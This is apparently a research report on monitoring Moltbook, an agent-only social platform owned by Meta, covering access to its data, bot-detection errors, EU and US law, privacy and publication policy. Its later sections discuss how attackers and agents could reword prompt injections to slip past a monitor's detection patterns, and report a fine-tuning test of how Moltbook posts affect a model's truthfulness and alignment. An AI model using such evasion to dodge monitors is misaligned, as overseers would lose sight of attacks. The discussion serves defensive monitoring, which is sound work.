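*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines what such tools leave out. During recent election campaigns, the researchers set up one test account on Instagram and one on TikTok, recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts, and looked for the same posts through the official research tools. They report that about 50% of the Instagram posts and 75% of the TikTok posts were available. For the available posts, the tools left out most of the accompanying data that a user's browser receives, including fields that seem to record fact-checks and limits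 on sharing.

The 50% figure is out of date. It matches the share of posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which was once Meta's threshold for full access. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current rule would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts. Those posts also came from one account's politically themed feed, which can't represent a whole platform. Still, Meta has improved coverage a great deal, and researchers who used the tool under all three rules could easily mistake the wider coverage for a surge in posting by small accounts.

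Deleted posts are a more lasting problem. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked the TikTok posts on 4 March 2025, 23% were no longer available, as were 46% of the political posts. Moderation could explain the difference, but the German election had taken place nine days earlier, and some campaigners may have deleted their own posts. This is hard to investigate because Meta and TikTok both require researchers to delete their copies of posts that have disappeared.

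These rules matter for Moltbook because Meta owns it. The research terms that Meta (2025) updated in December forbid researchers to take raw data out of the approved environment and let Meta end access "at any time and for any or no reason". The terms cover data from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, not Moltbook, but they allow Meta to add other tools. If Meta moved Moltbook's data into the Content Library, Gautam and colleagues couldn't publish new instalments of their archive, and nobody outside could rerun their calculations.

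The library's limit of 1,000 queries a week would also be an obstacle. If each query returned 50 posts, the number the Observatory's collector fetches per request, a monitor could store at most 50,000 posts a week. That is 35% of the volume at the March and April median, or about 70% of October's, and it would leave no queries for collecting comments.

Meta's own reports may not fill the gap. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) announced that the company's transparency reports would appear twice a year instead of quarterly from 2026, to fit the timetable of European reporting rules. That may be a reasonable way to save work, but anyone who needs prompt figures will have to wait longer.

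A complete shutdown of API access is less likely on an agent-only platform. Twitter could close its free API because people read tweets in an app or a browser. Moltbook's agents read and post through the API, so closing it would stop them all from posting. Meta could still limit reading to verified agents, lower the number of requests allowed or forbid copying in its terms. A monitor that visited as an ordinary agent would then have to choose between sampling slowly and breaking the rules. The best protection is a full copy of the site on servers that Meta doesn't control.

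### Can researchers trust the data a platform provides?

Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, was supposed to be the model for cooperation between Facebook and academics. It gave researchers a dataset on how Facebook users had viewed, clicked and shared links. Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* describes more than 10 trillion numbers covering 38 million links, each shared publicly more than 100 times.

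In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that a dataset Facebook had given researchers didn't match the company's new Widely Viewed Content Report (Tech Newsday, *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*, 2021). Facebook then admitted that it had left out US users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its users in the country. Researchers had been using the data for two years (Alba, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, 2021), and Facebook apologized to them (ETCentric, *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, 2021).

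In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier analysis with corrected data. Fake news received 7% of clicks on links in the corrected data, compared with 10% in the faulty data. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that the company didn't introduce it on purpose.

However, 7% was still far too high. In a separate panel of US internet users, the figure was 2.5%. The rest of the gap came from the dataset's documented rule of including only links with at least 100 public shares, which distorted the figure more than the error that nobody had known about. For the same number of views, people share fake news publicly more often than other links, so more of it passes the threshold. When the team applied the same threshold to the panel's data, the panel figure also rose to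 7%.

A platform can also change in the middle of a study. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Facebook ran experiments on its users. In one, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for about three months, and reported in 2023 that this had no detectable effect on political polarisation. According to a critique published in Science in 2024, Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the same period, and these had cut the misinformation in people's feeds by an estimated quarter.

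Schultz publicly mentioned the emergency measures in his November 2020 post, a few paragraphs before he described the experiments. But outsiders had no way to tell how large an effect the measures had.

The experiment is still a fair comparison for those months because participants were assigned feeds at random. But the ranked feed was unusually clean, so the results can't rule out that Facebook's normal ranking affects polarisation, though the critique doesn't show that it does.

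Meta's harm statistics have a break like the one in the OECD's incident database. In late 2025 the company reported that nudity and violent content had become more common on Facebook and Instagram, and bullying more common on Facebook. It attributed most of the increase to new training for the reviewers who label its samples.

Meta has handled some of its own changes well. Its *Widely Viewed Content Report* has a public log of corrections, where Meta recorded in November 2021 that a bug had sometimes counted email addresses as links. When the company changed how it counted links and domains in May 2022, it published lists by both the old and new methods for one edition.

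Moltbook's inflated early vote counts show that numbers from the platform's server can be badly wrong. If Meta offered an official dataset, researchers should accept it and keep collecting their own. Giglietto could spot the Facebook error because he had two sources to compare, though both came from the same company. Comparing Meta's data with an independent crawl would be a much stronger check.

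On agent-only platforms, a monitor can also account for mid-study changes by keeping a small group of users fixed, which was impossible with people on Facebook. It can run these agents on a model with downloadable weights, which no company can update without the monitor's knowledge, and leave their instructions and heartbeat settings unchanged for a year. If they start posting differently on the same day as the other agents, the cause is probably the platform's rules or what it shows them. If only the other agents change, a model update or their owners' edits are more likely.

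### How many Twitter accounts were bots?

For years, Twitter estimated that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake or spam. In 2022 Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying the company, put the figure at 10% or more. Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle* reports that his lawyers based this on a finding that 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam. The lawyers had used Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University.

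Botometer compares more than 1,000 features of an account, such as how often it tweets and who retweets it, with those of accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. It gives the account a score from 0 (like the humans) to 5 (like the bots). To get a percentage of bots, the user has to choose a cutoff score, and a lower cutoff gives an equal or higher percentage. Musk's lawyers didn't disclose their cutoff, and Kaicheng Yang, who maintained the tool, said their result "doesn't mean anything".

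The two sides also counted different things. Twitter estimated the number of fake and spam accounts, while Botometer is meant to detect automated ones. Automated accounts include some that aren't spam, such as one that tweets earthquake warnings, but not spammers who post the same advertisement by hand all day.

The tool had already drawn criticism. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer every day for three months on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were clearly politicians or openly labelled bots, and the rest came from a set of bots and humans compiled by Botometer's developers. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then simulated a population with 15% bots and applied a strict cutoff from an earlier German study, 0.76 on a scale of 0 to 1. About 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about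 80% of the bots.

Despite so many false alarms, the bot share in this case comes out far too low. Out of 100,000 accounts, 15,000 would be bots. The tool would flag 3,000 of those and about 2,100 humans, giving a bot share of 5.1%, a third of the true 15%. A less strict cutoff could make the share too high, and a researcher who doesn't know the tool's error rates can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

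Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the labelled bots that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had collected themselves scored above the cutoff on some days and below it on others, so a study's date could affect its result.

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) repeated the German study, which had found that 9.9% of the followers of political parties were bots in 2017. With the same cutoff in May 2019, they got 51.8%. They closely examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. Many of the accounts belonged to people who had tweeted only once or had stopped using Twitter.

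The second check used a study of vaccine tweets that had counted almost 198,000 bots. Of 121 flagged accounts, 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five used harmless automation, such as tweeting job advertisements.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best estimate of the number of bots among the German parties' followers is zero, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They found none in a sample of 109 flagged accounts, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or 7,300 of the 270,572 flagged accounts. They also didn't check the accounts that Botometer had rated as human, and they could have mistaken a bot that imitates people well for a person. Still, the original estimate of around 83,000 bots is no longer credible.

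Botometer's developers replied that their website warned users against treating every account that scored above an arbitrary cutoff as a bot, although published studies kept doing so. They also suggested that some of the German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test might really have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the cutoff and found one who did. The developers have since released a new version, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree is better overall, though they say it still has too little training data in other languages.

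Independent tests provide a stronger defence. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reports that in one such test, an early version of the tool caught over 90% of the bots in most of the collections. That is a good result, but it covers only known bots and doesn't show how many people the tool wrongly flags as bots, which was the critics' main complaint.

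Yang and his colleague Filippo Menczer make the best case in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022). They argue that many accounts mix human and automated behaviour, so any attempt to sort accounts into bots and humans will produce mistakes. They add that the overall percentage matters little to individual users, because bots tend to be more active in discussions about cryptocurrency than in discussions about cats. Both points are right, and they are also good reasons to distrust the many headlines that gave a single Botometer percentage.

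Yang and Menczer also point out that Twitter could see IP addresses and phone numbers, which outsiders can't. Platforms still publish estimates that depend on such private data. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. These figures probably rest on better evidence than any outside estimate, but outsiders can't check them.

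Monitors of Moltbook have the reverse problem of working out which accounts have a person behind the posts. Li's timing method has the same weakness as Botometer, because the share of "autonomous" agents depends on the threshold Li chose. Accounts that mixed human and automated behaviour were a hard-to-classify minority on Twitter, but nearly every Moltbook account has an owner who can step in at any time. A single percentage of "real" agents would therefore be even less informative than the percentage of bots on Twitter was. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for researchers, recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the setting under study and training a classifier on them. That advice also applies to Moltbook, but the labels would have to come from owners' records.

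Monitors should also let others check their labels. Gallwitz and Kreil could inspect the vaccine study's accounts only because its researchers shared the list, and they say that no other team they asked did so. Publishing such a list for Twitter would have publicly labelled a paediatrician a bot. Publishing the names of flagged agents on Moltbook should do less harm, but each agent's profile shows the X handle of the person who claimed it.

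## Do researchers have a right to collect and publish the data?

Researchers have no special right to Moltbook's data, but no clear rule stops them from copying its public posts. EU law entitles researchers to data from the largest platforms, but Moltbook is far too small to qualify. US courts have mostly sided with people who copy public pages without logging in. Publishing statistics is fairly safe, but publishing the posts themselves is riskier because some contain information about people and it is unclear who owns the text.

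### What do Moltbook's terms say?

Moltbook started with five short rules, under which agents were responsible for what they posted and owners were supposed to monitor them. Formal terms replaced these rules within days of the purchase. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* quotes the main clause, which makes owners "solely responsible" for anything their agents do or fail to do.

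That article, which its author wrote with help from ChatGPT, doesn't mention a ban on automated collection, and neither does the report by Digital Today. Both are about liability, so the omission is only weak evidence that no ban exists. A monitor should check the terms themselves before it starts and keep dated copies, as with the instruction files.

Meta's general *Terms of Service* forbid anyone to collect data from its products "using automated means" without permission, whether or not they are logged in. ConductAtlas' *Automated Data Collection Restrictions* shows that the clause was still there on 12 September 2026. The terms apply to all Meta products unless Meta expressly states that separate terms apply instead. Moltbook has its own terms, so the ban probably doesn't cover it. But if those terms don't expressly replace the general ones, Meta could argue that both apply.

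A complete ban on automated data collection would make little sense on Moltbook, because every agent there reads by automated means. Facebook's *Automated Data Collection* (2025) tells developers to send requests only to graph.facebook.com, and an agent that followed this rule could not reach Moltbook. Meta has arguably given agents permission to read by offering an API, but whether that permission extends to copying the whole site is untested.

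A monitor's position also depends on whether it has accepted the platform's terms. Brach and colleagues collected their data without logging in, so they did not accept the terms through an account. A monitor that runs its own agents, for example to record what the feed shows them, has to register them, which makes it their owner and responsible for whatever they do. After the purchase, Meta reportedly cancelled the existing API keys and made owners accept the new terms to get replacements, so a monitor that uses a key has probably accepted those terms.

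Official access doesn't seem to be an alternative, because the research tools that Meta listed three months before the purchase don't cover Moltbook.

### What can researchers demand under EU law?

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers two ways to get data from a very large platform. Both are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and public health. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article in full, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator, explains how the two ways work.

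| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits | The same, but only if they belong to a research organisation |
| Who handles the request | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| What they can get | Whatever the platform shows publicly, in real time where possible | In principle, any relevant data the platform holds |
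| How long it takes | "Without undue delay" | Normally up to 80 working days for the regulator to decide |
| Can they share the data? | Only for the permitted research, and with personal data protected | Not with anyone outside the application, including reviewers |

The internal data would fill several gaps in outside research on Moltbook. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of what researchers can request, including records of which content each user saw, the results of experiments with new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. On Moltbook, such data could show how many agents had read a malicious post. Server logs of heartbeat downloads, which would help with attribution, would presumably qualify too.

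A platform can ask the regulator to change a request only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The Commission adds that commercial considerations may justify a different form of access, but not an automatic refusal.

However, this procedure is badly suited to monthly statistics. Eighty working days is about 16 weeks, and researchers who want data for longer than the regulator approved have to apply again. It would work better for an occasional audit, in which a team with internal data checks whether the public figures are right.

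The public-data route suits a regular report much better. But the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the 2025 regulation doesn't cover this route, so platforms have more freedom to decide how the application process works.

### Is Moltbook big enough to count?

Both rights apply only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

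Agents don't count as users under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because they are neither natural nor legal persons. DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* explains that the Act counts "recipients", who must be one or the other. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) adds that platforms may leave out bots they can identify, and that people who read a site without logging in do count. This guidance isn't binding, but the definition of a recipient is in the Act itself.

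An owner probably counts once, however many agents they have. It is untested whether an owner counts in a month when only their agent visits the site, but the answer wouldn't change whether the site reaches the threshold. Even if each of the 2.9 million registered agents had a different European owner, those owners would make up only 6.4% of the threshold.

Human spectators would have to make up the rest of the user count. Threads, Meta's rival to X, has more than 500 million monthly users worldwide but 41 million in the EU, according to Relevant Audience's *Meta's EU filing puts Instagram at 297 million users*, a marketing site's summary. If Moltbook had the same share of visitors in the EU, it would need about 550 million visitors a month worldwide to reach 45 million there.

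Counting people rather than accounts makes sense. One researcher's agent registered 500,000 accounts on Moltbook. If accounts counted, 90 people who each did the same could make any small forum qualify as a very large platform.

The Commission assesses each service separately, so Meta's size doesn't bring Moltbook under the stricter rules. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp Very Large Online Platform under Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that only WhatsApp's public Channels feature counts as an online platform, and that private messaging is not covered by the rules. If Meta made Moltbook a feature of Facebook or Instagram, which the Commission has already designated, researchers would have a much better claim to its data.

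### What does a smaller platform have to publish?

Smaller platforms must still disclose some useful data. Article 24 of the Act requires them to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Article 15 requires a yearly report on content moderation, including how much content the platform restricted and how accurate its automated tools are.

Companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt from both duties. Moltbook was almost certainly exempt while it was independent, but it very likely isn't now, because the EU's test of company size includes the parent company.

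It is less clear when Meta must start publishing user numbers. A platform that stops being small gets another 12 months before it has to publish them, so Meta might argue that it can wait until March 2027. The opposing argument is that Meta itself now provides the service and was never small. Nobody has tested either argument. The extra year doesn't apply to the moderation report.

The user figure could be the first official estimate of how many people use Moltbook, though only for the EU. The moderation report could help show whether malicious posts fell because attackers posted fewer of them or because Moltbook removed them. Peers explains that national authorities enforce the rules for platforms below the threshold. For Meta, that authority is the Irish regulator.

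### Has the EU enforced researchers' rights?

The Commission has issued one fine that involved researcher access. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first decision against a platform under the Act. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three violations: misleading blue ticks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers public data.

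The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer collect X's data independently and that the official application process was full of obstacles. X had 90 working days to fix this. The Commission objected in particular to X's terms, which banned eligible researchers from scraping (copying pages with a program). So in the Commission's view, a designated platform can't use its terms to stop qualified researchers from copying public posts.

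Meta is also under investigation. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes a settlement about how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, not about researchers' access to data.

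None of this directly protects anyone who copies data from Moltbook, but it shows that the Commission will act on researchers' behalf once a platform is big enough.

### Have US courts allowed people to copy public posts?

US law gives researchers no comparable right to demand data, so the question is whether a platform can stop them from collecting it. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably doesn't violate the main US anti-hacking law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ, the company copying the profiles, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A monitor can therefore comply with the anti-hacking law and still lose a contract case.

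In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in Meta v. Bright Data, its suit against a company that collects and sells web data. The judge found that Meta's terms restricted people using Facebook and Instagram, and that copying public pages while logged out didn't count as "use".

Meta's current terms, dated 1 January 2025, seem to close that gap by banning automated collection "regardless of whether" the collector is logged in. The new wording may well bind people with a Facebook account. It seems less likely to bind someone who has never agreed to the terms, but this is untested.

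In May 2024 another judge in the same court went further in X v. Bright Data, dismissing X's lawsuit partly because X's users own their posts and X only has a licence to use them. The judge reasoned that federal copyright law decides who may copy such material, so X couldn't use its contract to create a private version of copyright. The judge also rejected X's claim that the scraping interfered with its servers, because X hadn't plausibly described any harm to them.

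Meta's general terms also leave ownership with users, so the same argument could work against Meta. The part about servers is a good reason to collect slowly. Brach and colleagues sent four requests at a time and paused for one second between batches, a rate they describe as far below the site's normal traffic.

The third case is closest to what a monitor does. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts from X and reported on hate speech there. X said the reports had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 a judge dismissed the lawsuit, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. The judge decided that X couldn't recover these losses by calling the case a contract dispute, but didn't rule that the scraping was legal. The non-profit had to defend itself in court for almost eight months before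 the dismissal, and a small university team might not be able to afford such a defense.

These three rulings favour monitors, but they come from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges. A US researcher can probably copy Moltbook's public posts legally without an account, though the law isn't settled. A researcher who has accepted terms that forbid copying is in a weaker legal position.

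Congress could settle the matter but hasn't. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill senators first introduced in 2022, would have protected researchers and journalists who collect public data responsibly. But it was written for platforms with tens of millions of US users, so Moltbook might have been too small for it as well.

### Do state AI laws require Moltbook to report incidents?

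California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models, but not the platforms where agents meet, to report serious AI safety incidents. The California law has applied since January 2026 and normally gives developers 15 days to report. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours.

Meta develops large models, so it probably has duties under both laws for its own systems. Neither law makes it report what agents running on Claude or DeepSeek do on Moltbook. An ordinary scam or a leaked password wouldn't qualify anyway, because California's definition covers events such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The reports go to state officials. California will publish a yearly summary, but it will combine and anonymise the details, so the summary will be of little use for studying any particular platform.

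### Are an agent's posts personal data?

Some Moltbook researchers have assumed that a site for agents raises no privacy issues. Gautam and colleagues write that their archive involves no human subjects and needed no approval from an ethics board. Manik and Wang, who used the archive, say that it contains no personal data.

The second claim is wrong under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, and a username can be enough to identify someone. It is settled law that the archive's X handles are personal data wherever they lead to an identifiable person, and that the GDPR still covers information that has been made public. An ethics board's rules are a separate matter. The GDPR also applies in Norway, where the Observatory is based.

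It is less clear whether the posts themselves are personal data. A post about sorting algorithms contains no information about the agent's owner. But if an agent posts "my human was fired today" on a profile that shows the owner's handle, the post is very likely personal data about the owner, even though a program wrote it. A post can also identify other people, such as the owner's boss.

Some posts may reveal information that the GDPR gives extra protection, such as religion or health. For example, one agent reminds its owner's family to pray five times a day. If its profile identified the owner, a post about the reminders would reveal the owner's religion. The GDPR relaxes its rules for sensitive information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but here an agent published it, perhaps without the owner knowing. I know of no court decision on whether that counts as the owner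 making it public.

An agent's posts may reveal things about its owner even if they never mention the owner. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents on Moltbook resemble their owners. According to the paper, Moltbook is unlikely to be causing this by feeding owners' tweets to their agents, because its privacy policy says that signing in with X provides only a username, display name, profile picture and email address. The policy doesn't prove what Moltbook does, but the paper adds that reading tweets for 1.6 million accounts would be expensive. If agents do pick up their owners' traits, someone with enough of an agent's posts might be able to infer things the owner never chose to share.

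The GDPR doesn't forbid this research. The Commission's 2025 regulation names two legal grounds that researchers with vetted access can use: a task in the public interest, and a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. One of these would probably cover a well-run monitor too. The GDPR also relaxes some rules for research. For example, a monitor may not have to notify each owner individually if that would take disproportionate effort.

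The monitor remains legally responsible for the data it holds. Getting the data from Meta wouldn't change this, because Meta's research terms make each researcher an "independent controller", the party responsible for how the data is used.

Publishing the total number of prompt injections reveals nothing about any owner. Publishing every post with the owners' handles is much harder to justify, because researchers can't delete the copies others have downloaded when an owner asks for deletion. Brach and colleagues reduced this risk by filtering out personal information before release.

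### Who owns what an agent writes?

In the US, a work needs a human author to have copyright. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in Thaler v. Perlmutter, a case about an image that Thaler said his machine had made alone. The US Copyright Office has concluded that writing a prompt doesn't normally make someone the author of what the model produces. So a post that an agent wrote on its own probably has no copyright, but the agent's owner may hold the copyright in a post they dictated word for word.

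The two kinds of post can't be told apart from public data, so nobody can sort a whole archive into protected and unprotected text. The hundreds of thousands of one-line token claims from February are too short and formulaic for copyright, but most of the other posts have no clear status.

EU copyright law points towards the same answer because it requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, but how much an owner has to contribute is untested. The 2019 Copyright Directive helps with collection by letting research organisations copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyse it with software, and a contract can't take this right away. A German university such as Passau could therefore rely on it even if Moltbook's terms banned text mining. This protects the university against a copyright claim, but it doesn't oblige Moltbook to keep its API open or give the university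 a right to publish the whole collection.

Researchers can't license text they don't own. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset built from other people's web pages, handles this fairly carefully. It applies an open licence to the files created for the dataset and states that copyright in the original pages stays with the publishers. But those files include page content converted to a simpler format, and this doesn't remove the author's rights in the words.

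The people who run a Moltbook monitor can safely put an open licence on their code, and on their labels and statistical tables if these don't reproduce the posts. They should say that they claim no rights in the posts and can't grant any. An open licence on the entire archive could mislead a company into thinking it may reuse every post, including those that people wrote themselves.

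## What should a regular report publish, what should it hold back, and who should run it?

A monthly report on Moltbook should publish its totals, definitions and coverage, and keep owners' handles and working attacks out of its public files. Posts are the hardest case, because outsiders need the text to check the totals, but the text can expose the people behind the agents. A university group could produce most of the report from public data. The rest depends on Meta's server logs, which someone outside Meta should check.

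### Which numbers are safe to publish?

Totals for the whole site carry almost no risk because they identify nobody. A daily count of posts, active agents or suspected attacks can show that something is changing.

Totals for small groups are riskier. Brach and colleagues found 3,628 submolts in Moltbook's first 12 days, most of them with fewer than 100 posts. If a report stated that one of the three agents in a submolt about a rare illness had leaked a phone number, the other two owners could easily guess whose agent it was. Leaving out that submolt's figure wouldn't help if the report gave the site total and the figure for every other submolt, because a reader could find the missing figure by subtraction. Statistics offices merge small groups to prevent this. A monitor could do the same with submolts that have fewer than ten active agents, though an attack confined to one of them would then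 be hard to see in the public figures.

Network measures such as reciprocity are also safe to publish as single numbers. Releasing the full list of who commented on whom would let others recalculate them, but it can expose accounts even if names are removed. For example, the account that commented on 3,473 others in February would be easy to recognise from that number alone.

### Can a dataset include the posts without exposing owners?

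Existing datasets differ widely in how they treat identifying information. Gautam and colleagues release the text unaltered, along with agents' names and owners' X handles. Brach and colleagues mask personal details but keep agents' names. *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits the author of each of its 44,376 posts to reduce the risk of privacy breaches.

| | Gautam and colleagues | Brach and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
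|---|---|---|---|
| Text of posts | unaltered | personal details and keys masked | included |
| Agents' names | included | included | removed |
| Owners' X handles | included | not included | not included |
| Follow graph | withheld | not included | not included |
| Text of attacks | included | included | included, with a harm label |

Full text is the most valuable thing a monitor can release, because others can use it to correct labels or run a better detector on old posts. It also contains a lot of personal information. Brach and colleagues used Presidio, a Microsoft program that searches for personal details, to mask 3,240 apparent phone numbers, 2,176 email addresses and 541 US Social Security numbers. Some will be false alarms, since the program mostly matches patterns.

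Masking also makes scams harder to investigate. Of the 13,373 items the team masked, 7,203 were cryptocurrency addresses, which an investigator would need to connect scam posts that direct money to the same wallet. It would be better to replace each address with a random code and use the same code wherever the address appears.

Removing authors' names gives owners only limited protection. Most of the posts in Jiang and colleagues' dataset should also be in the Observatory's archive, with their agents' names. Anyone could match the two by text and recover the author of any shared post with unique wording.

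Owners' handles let researchers see when fifty agreeing agents belong to one person. Anyone can look up a single owner on Moltbook, but the archive lets people search 175,886 profiles at once, and it may keep a handle after the owner has deleted the agent. A monitor could replace handles with codes, and researchers could still count owners. It would also have to replace agents' names, because each agent's public profile shows its owner's handle. Even then, a reader could find an agent by searching for a sentence from one of its posts, so a public file of unaltered posts can't hide who owns the agents while Moltbook is online.

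The most sensible compromise is a public file with codes and labels but no text, and a separate file with the text for researchers who apply.

The follow graph, which records which agents follow which, could help researchers find groups of accounts that work together. Gautam and colleagues withhold it because clusters of agents might reveal that they share an operator. This choice is odd because they publish owners' handles, which often reveal the same thing directly. The graph would add most to the handles when one person runs agents under several X accounts, and investigators of manipulation would want to find such people. Approved researchers should probably have the graph, and the handles should come out of the public file.

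### Do the Observatory's reasons for publishing attacks hold up?

Gautam and colleagues say they included prompt injections unaltered mainly because researchers need real examples to test detectors and because anyone who uses Moltbook's API can already read the posts.

The first reason is good. Most tests of agents' defences use attacks that researchers invented, and these may differ from what attackers actually write.

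The second is only partly right. Finding the 9,247 flagged posts by hand would mean reading 2.6 million posts, but the team's public toolkit can pick them out on a laptop. An attacker could then sort them by number of comments to see which attracted the most attention. The archive may also preserve attacks that Moltbook has since deleted and that can no longer be retrieved through the API.

Still, the extra danger from old injections is probably small, since current models largely ignored simple ones in Zenity's trials. But a monitor that finds a new injection method that works should warn the platform first and publish only a count until there is a fix.

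Publishing the detection patterns also lets attackers reword their posts to avoid them. To detect this, the monitor could keep a second set of patterns private. If the rate fell on the public set but not on the private one, attackers would probably be avoiding the public patterns. To prove that it hadn't changed the private set, the monitor could publish a cryptographic hash of it at the start of the year. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is edited at all. When the monitor released the private patterns a year later, anyone could check that they matched the hash.

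### Did the archive need an ethics review?

Gautam and colleagues say that it didn't, because AI agents wrote all the content and the research therefore involved no human subjects.

That premise is wrong for some posts, since owners can dictate them. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's decision to withhold the follow graph for the sake of human operators. The team concedes in its paper that operators may not have expected or agreed to have their agents' posts archived.

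The team's better argument is that researchers routinely archive public social media posts. An ethics board might have accepted it and let the project go ahead unchanged. But people on Reddit choose what to post about themselves, whereas an agent can publish something about its owner that the owner has never seen.

A review could also have caught a practical mistake. The paper says the Observatory collects no authentication tokens. But the Observatory stores unaltered posts from the same days in which Brach and colleagues found apparent keys and passwords, so it very likely holds some of them. A regular monitor should get a review before it starts and another whenever it begins to collect a new kind of data.

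### Does publishing the figures change them?

If a monitor publishes a ranking of agents by number of posts, owners have a reason to make their agents post more. The busiest agent in the Observatory's archive averaged about 182 posts a day, so an agent that posted every seven minutes could take first place, if Moltbook's limits allowed it. Someone promoting a crypto token might consider that cheap advertising.

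Indirect evidence suggests that agents would respond to an outside ranking of accounts. Brach and colleagues found karma and upvotes among the most prominent topics on Moltbook, and they cite earlier work in which agents shifted their posts towards what others upvoted. This evidence concerns Moltbook's own votes, though, and nobody seems to have tested the effect of an outside ranking. A monitor can mostly avoid influencing agents by publishing the share of posts from the ten busiest accounts without naming them.

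Agents might also read the report. An agent that learned which phrases the monitor treats as suspicious could avoid them, and a report that quoted a prompt injection word for word would deliver it to every agent that opened the page. This is still conjecture, but a monitor could test it by putting a unique, harmless phrase in each edition and searching Moltbook for it. A match would show that the report had reached the site, although an agent's owner might have pasted the phrase in.

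The third route is training data. If developers train new models on archived Moltbook posts, agents running on those models may write more like Moltbook agents, and a monitor could mistake that for a trend among agents.

Brach and colleagues tested part of this. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct further on either about 232,000 Moltbook posts or an equal number of Reddit samples, at three levels of intensity for each. They measured how often each version chose the true answer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another model, DeepSeek-3.2, scored each version's answers to a set of probing questions for alignment, which roughly means how well the answers fit the behaviour expected of a safe assistant.

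| Extra training | Truthful answers, Moltbook | Truthful answers, Reddit | Alignment out of 100, Moltbook | Alignment out of 100, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 36.6% | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% | 90.6 | 92.5 |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% | 92.5 | 86.9 |

Training on Moltbook made the model much less truthful, but so did training on Reddit. The most that Moltbook training trailed Reddit training was 22 of the test's 817 questions, at the high level, and that gap could easily be chance.

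The alignment scores are even less clear. The paper describes a consistent decline to 70–80 after training on Moltbook, but the score never fell below 80 and was almost back to normal at the highest level.

The experiment also concentrated the posts far more than ordinary training would, since they contain about 23 million words and developers train large models on trillions. The team did not test whether the retrained models would post differently on Moltbook, so the effect on a monitor's figures has been argued but not shown.

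### What do the safeguards cost?

Publishing only totals protects owners best, but it prevents outsiders from finding errors like the one in Facebook's link data. A monitor that doesn't release the text it collects should at least let another team inspect that text.

Waiting a week to publish makes a report more complete and hardly less useful, because nearly all votes and comments arrive within a day. Holding back the text for three months would give owners time to delete posts they regret, but it would slow investigations such as the volunteers' search for other sites that OpenAI's agents had used.

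Requiring people to apply for access to the text prevents casual misuse, but somebody has to read the applications and decide whether a journalist counts as a researcher. It also can't protect posts already in a public archive.

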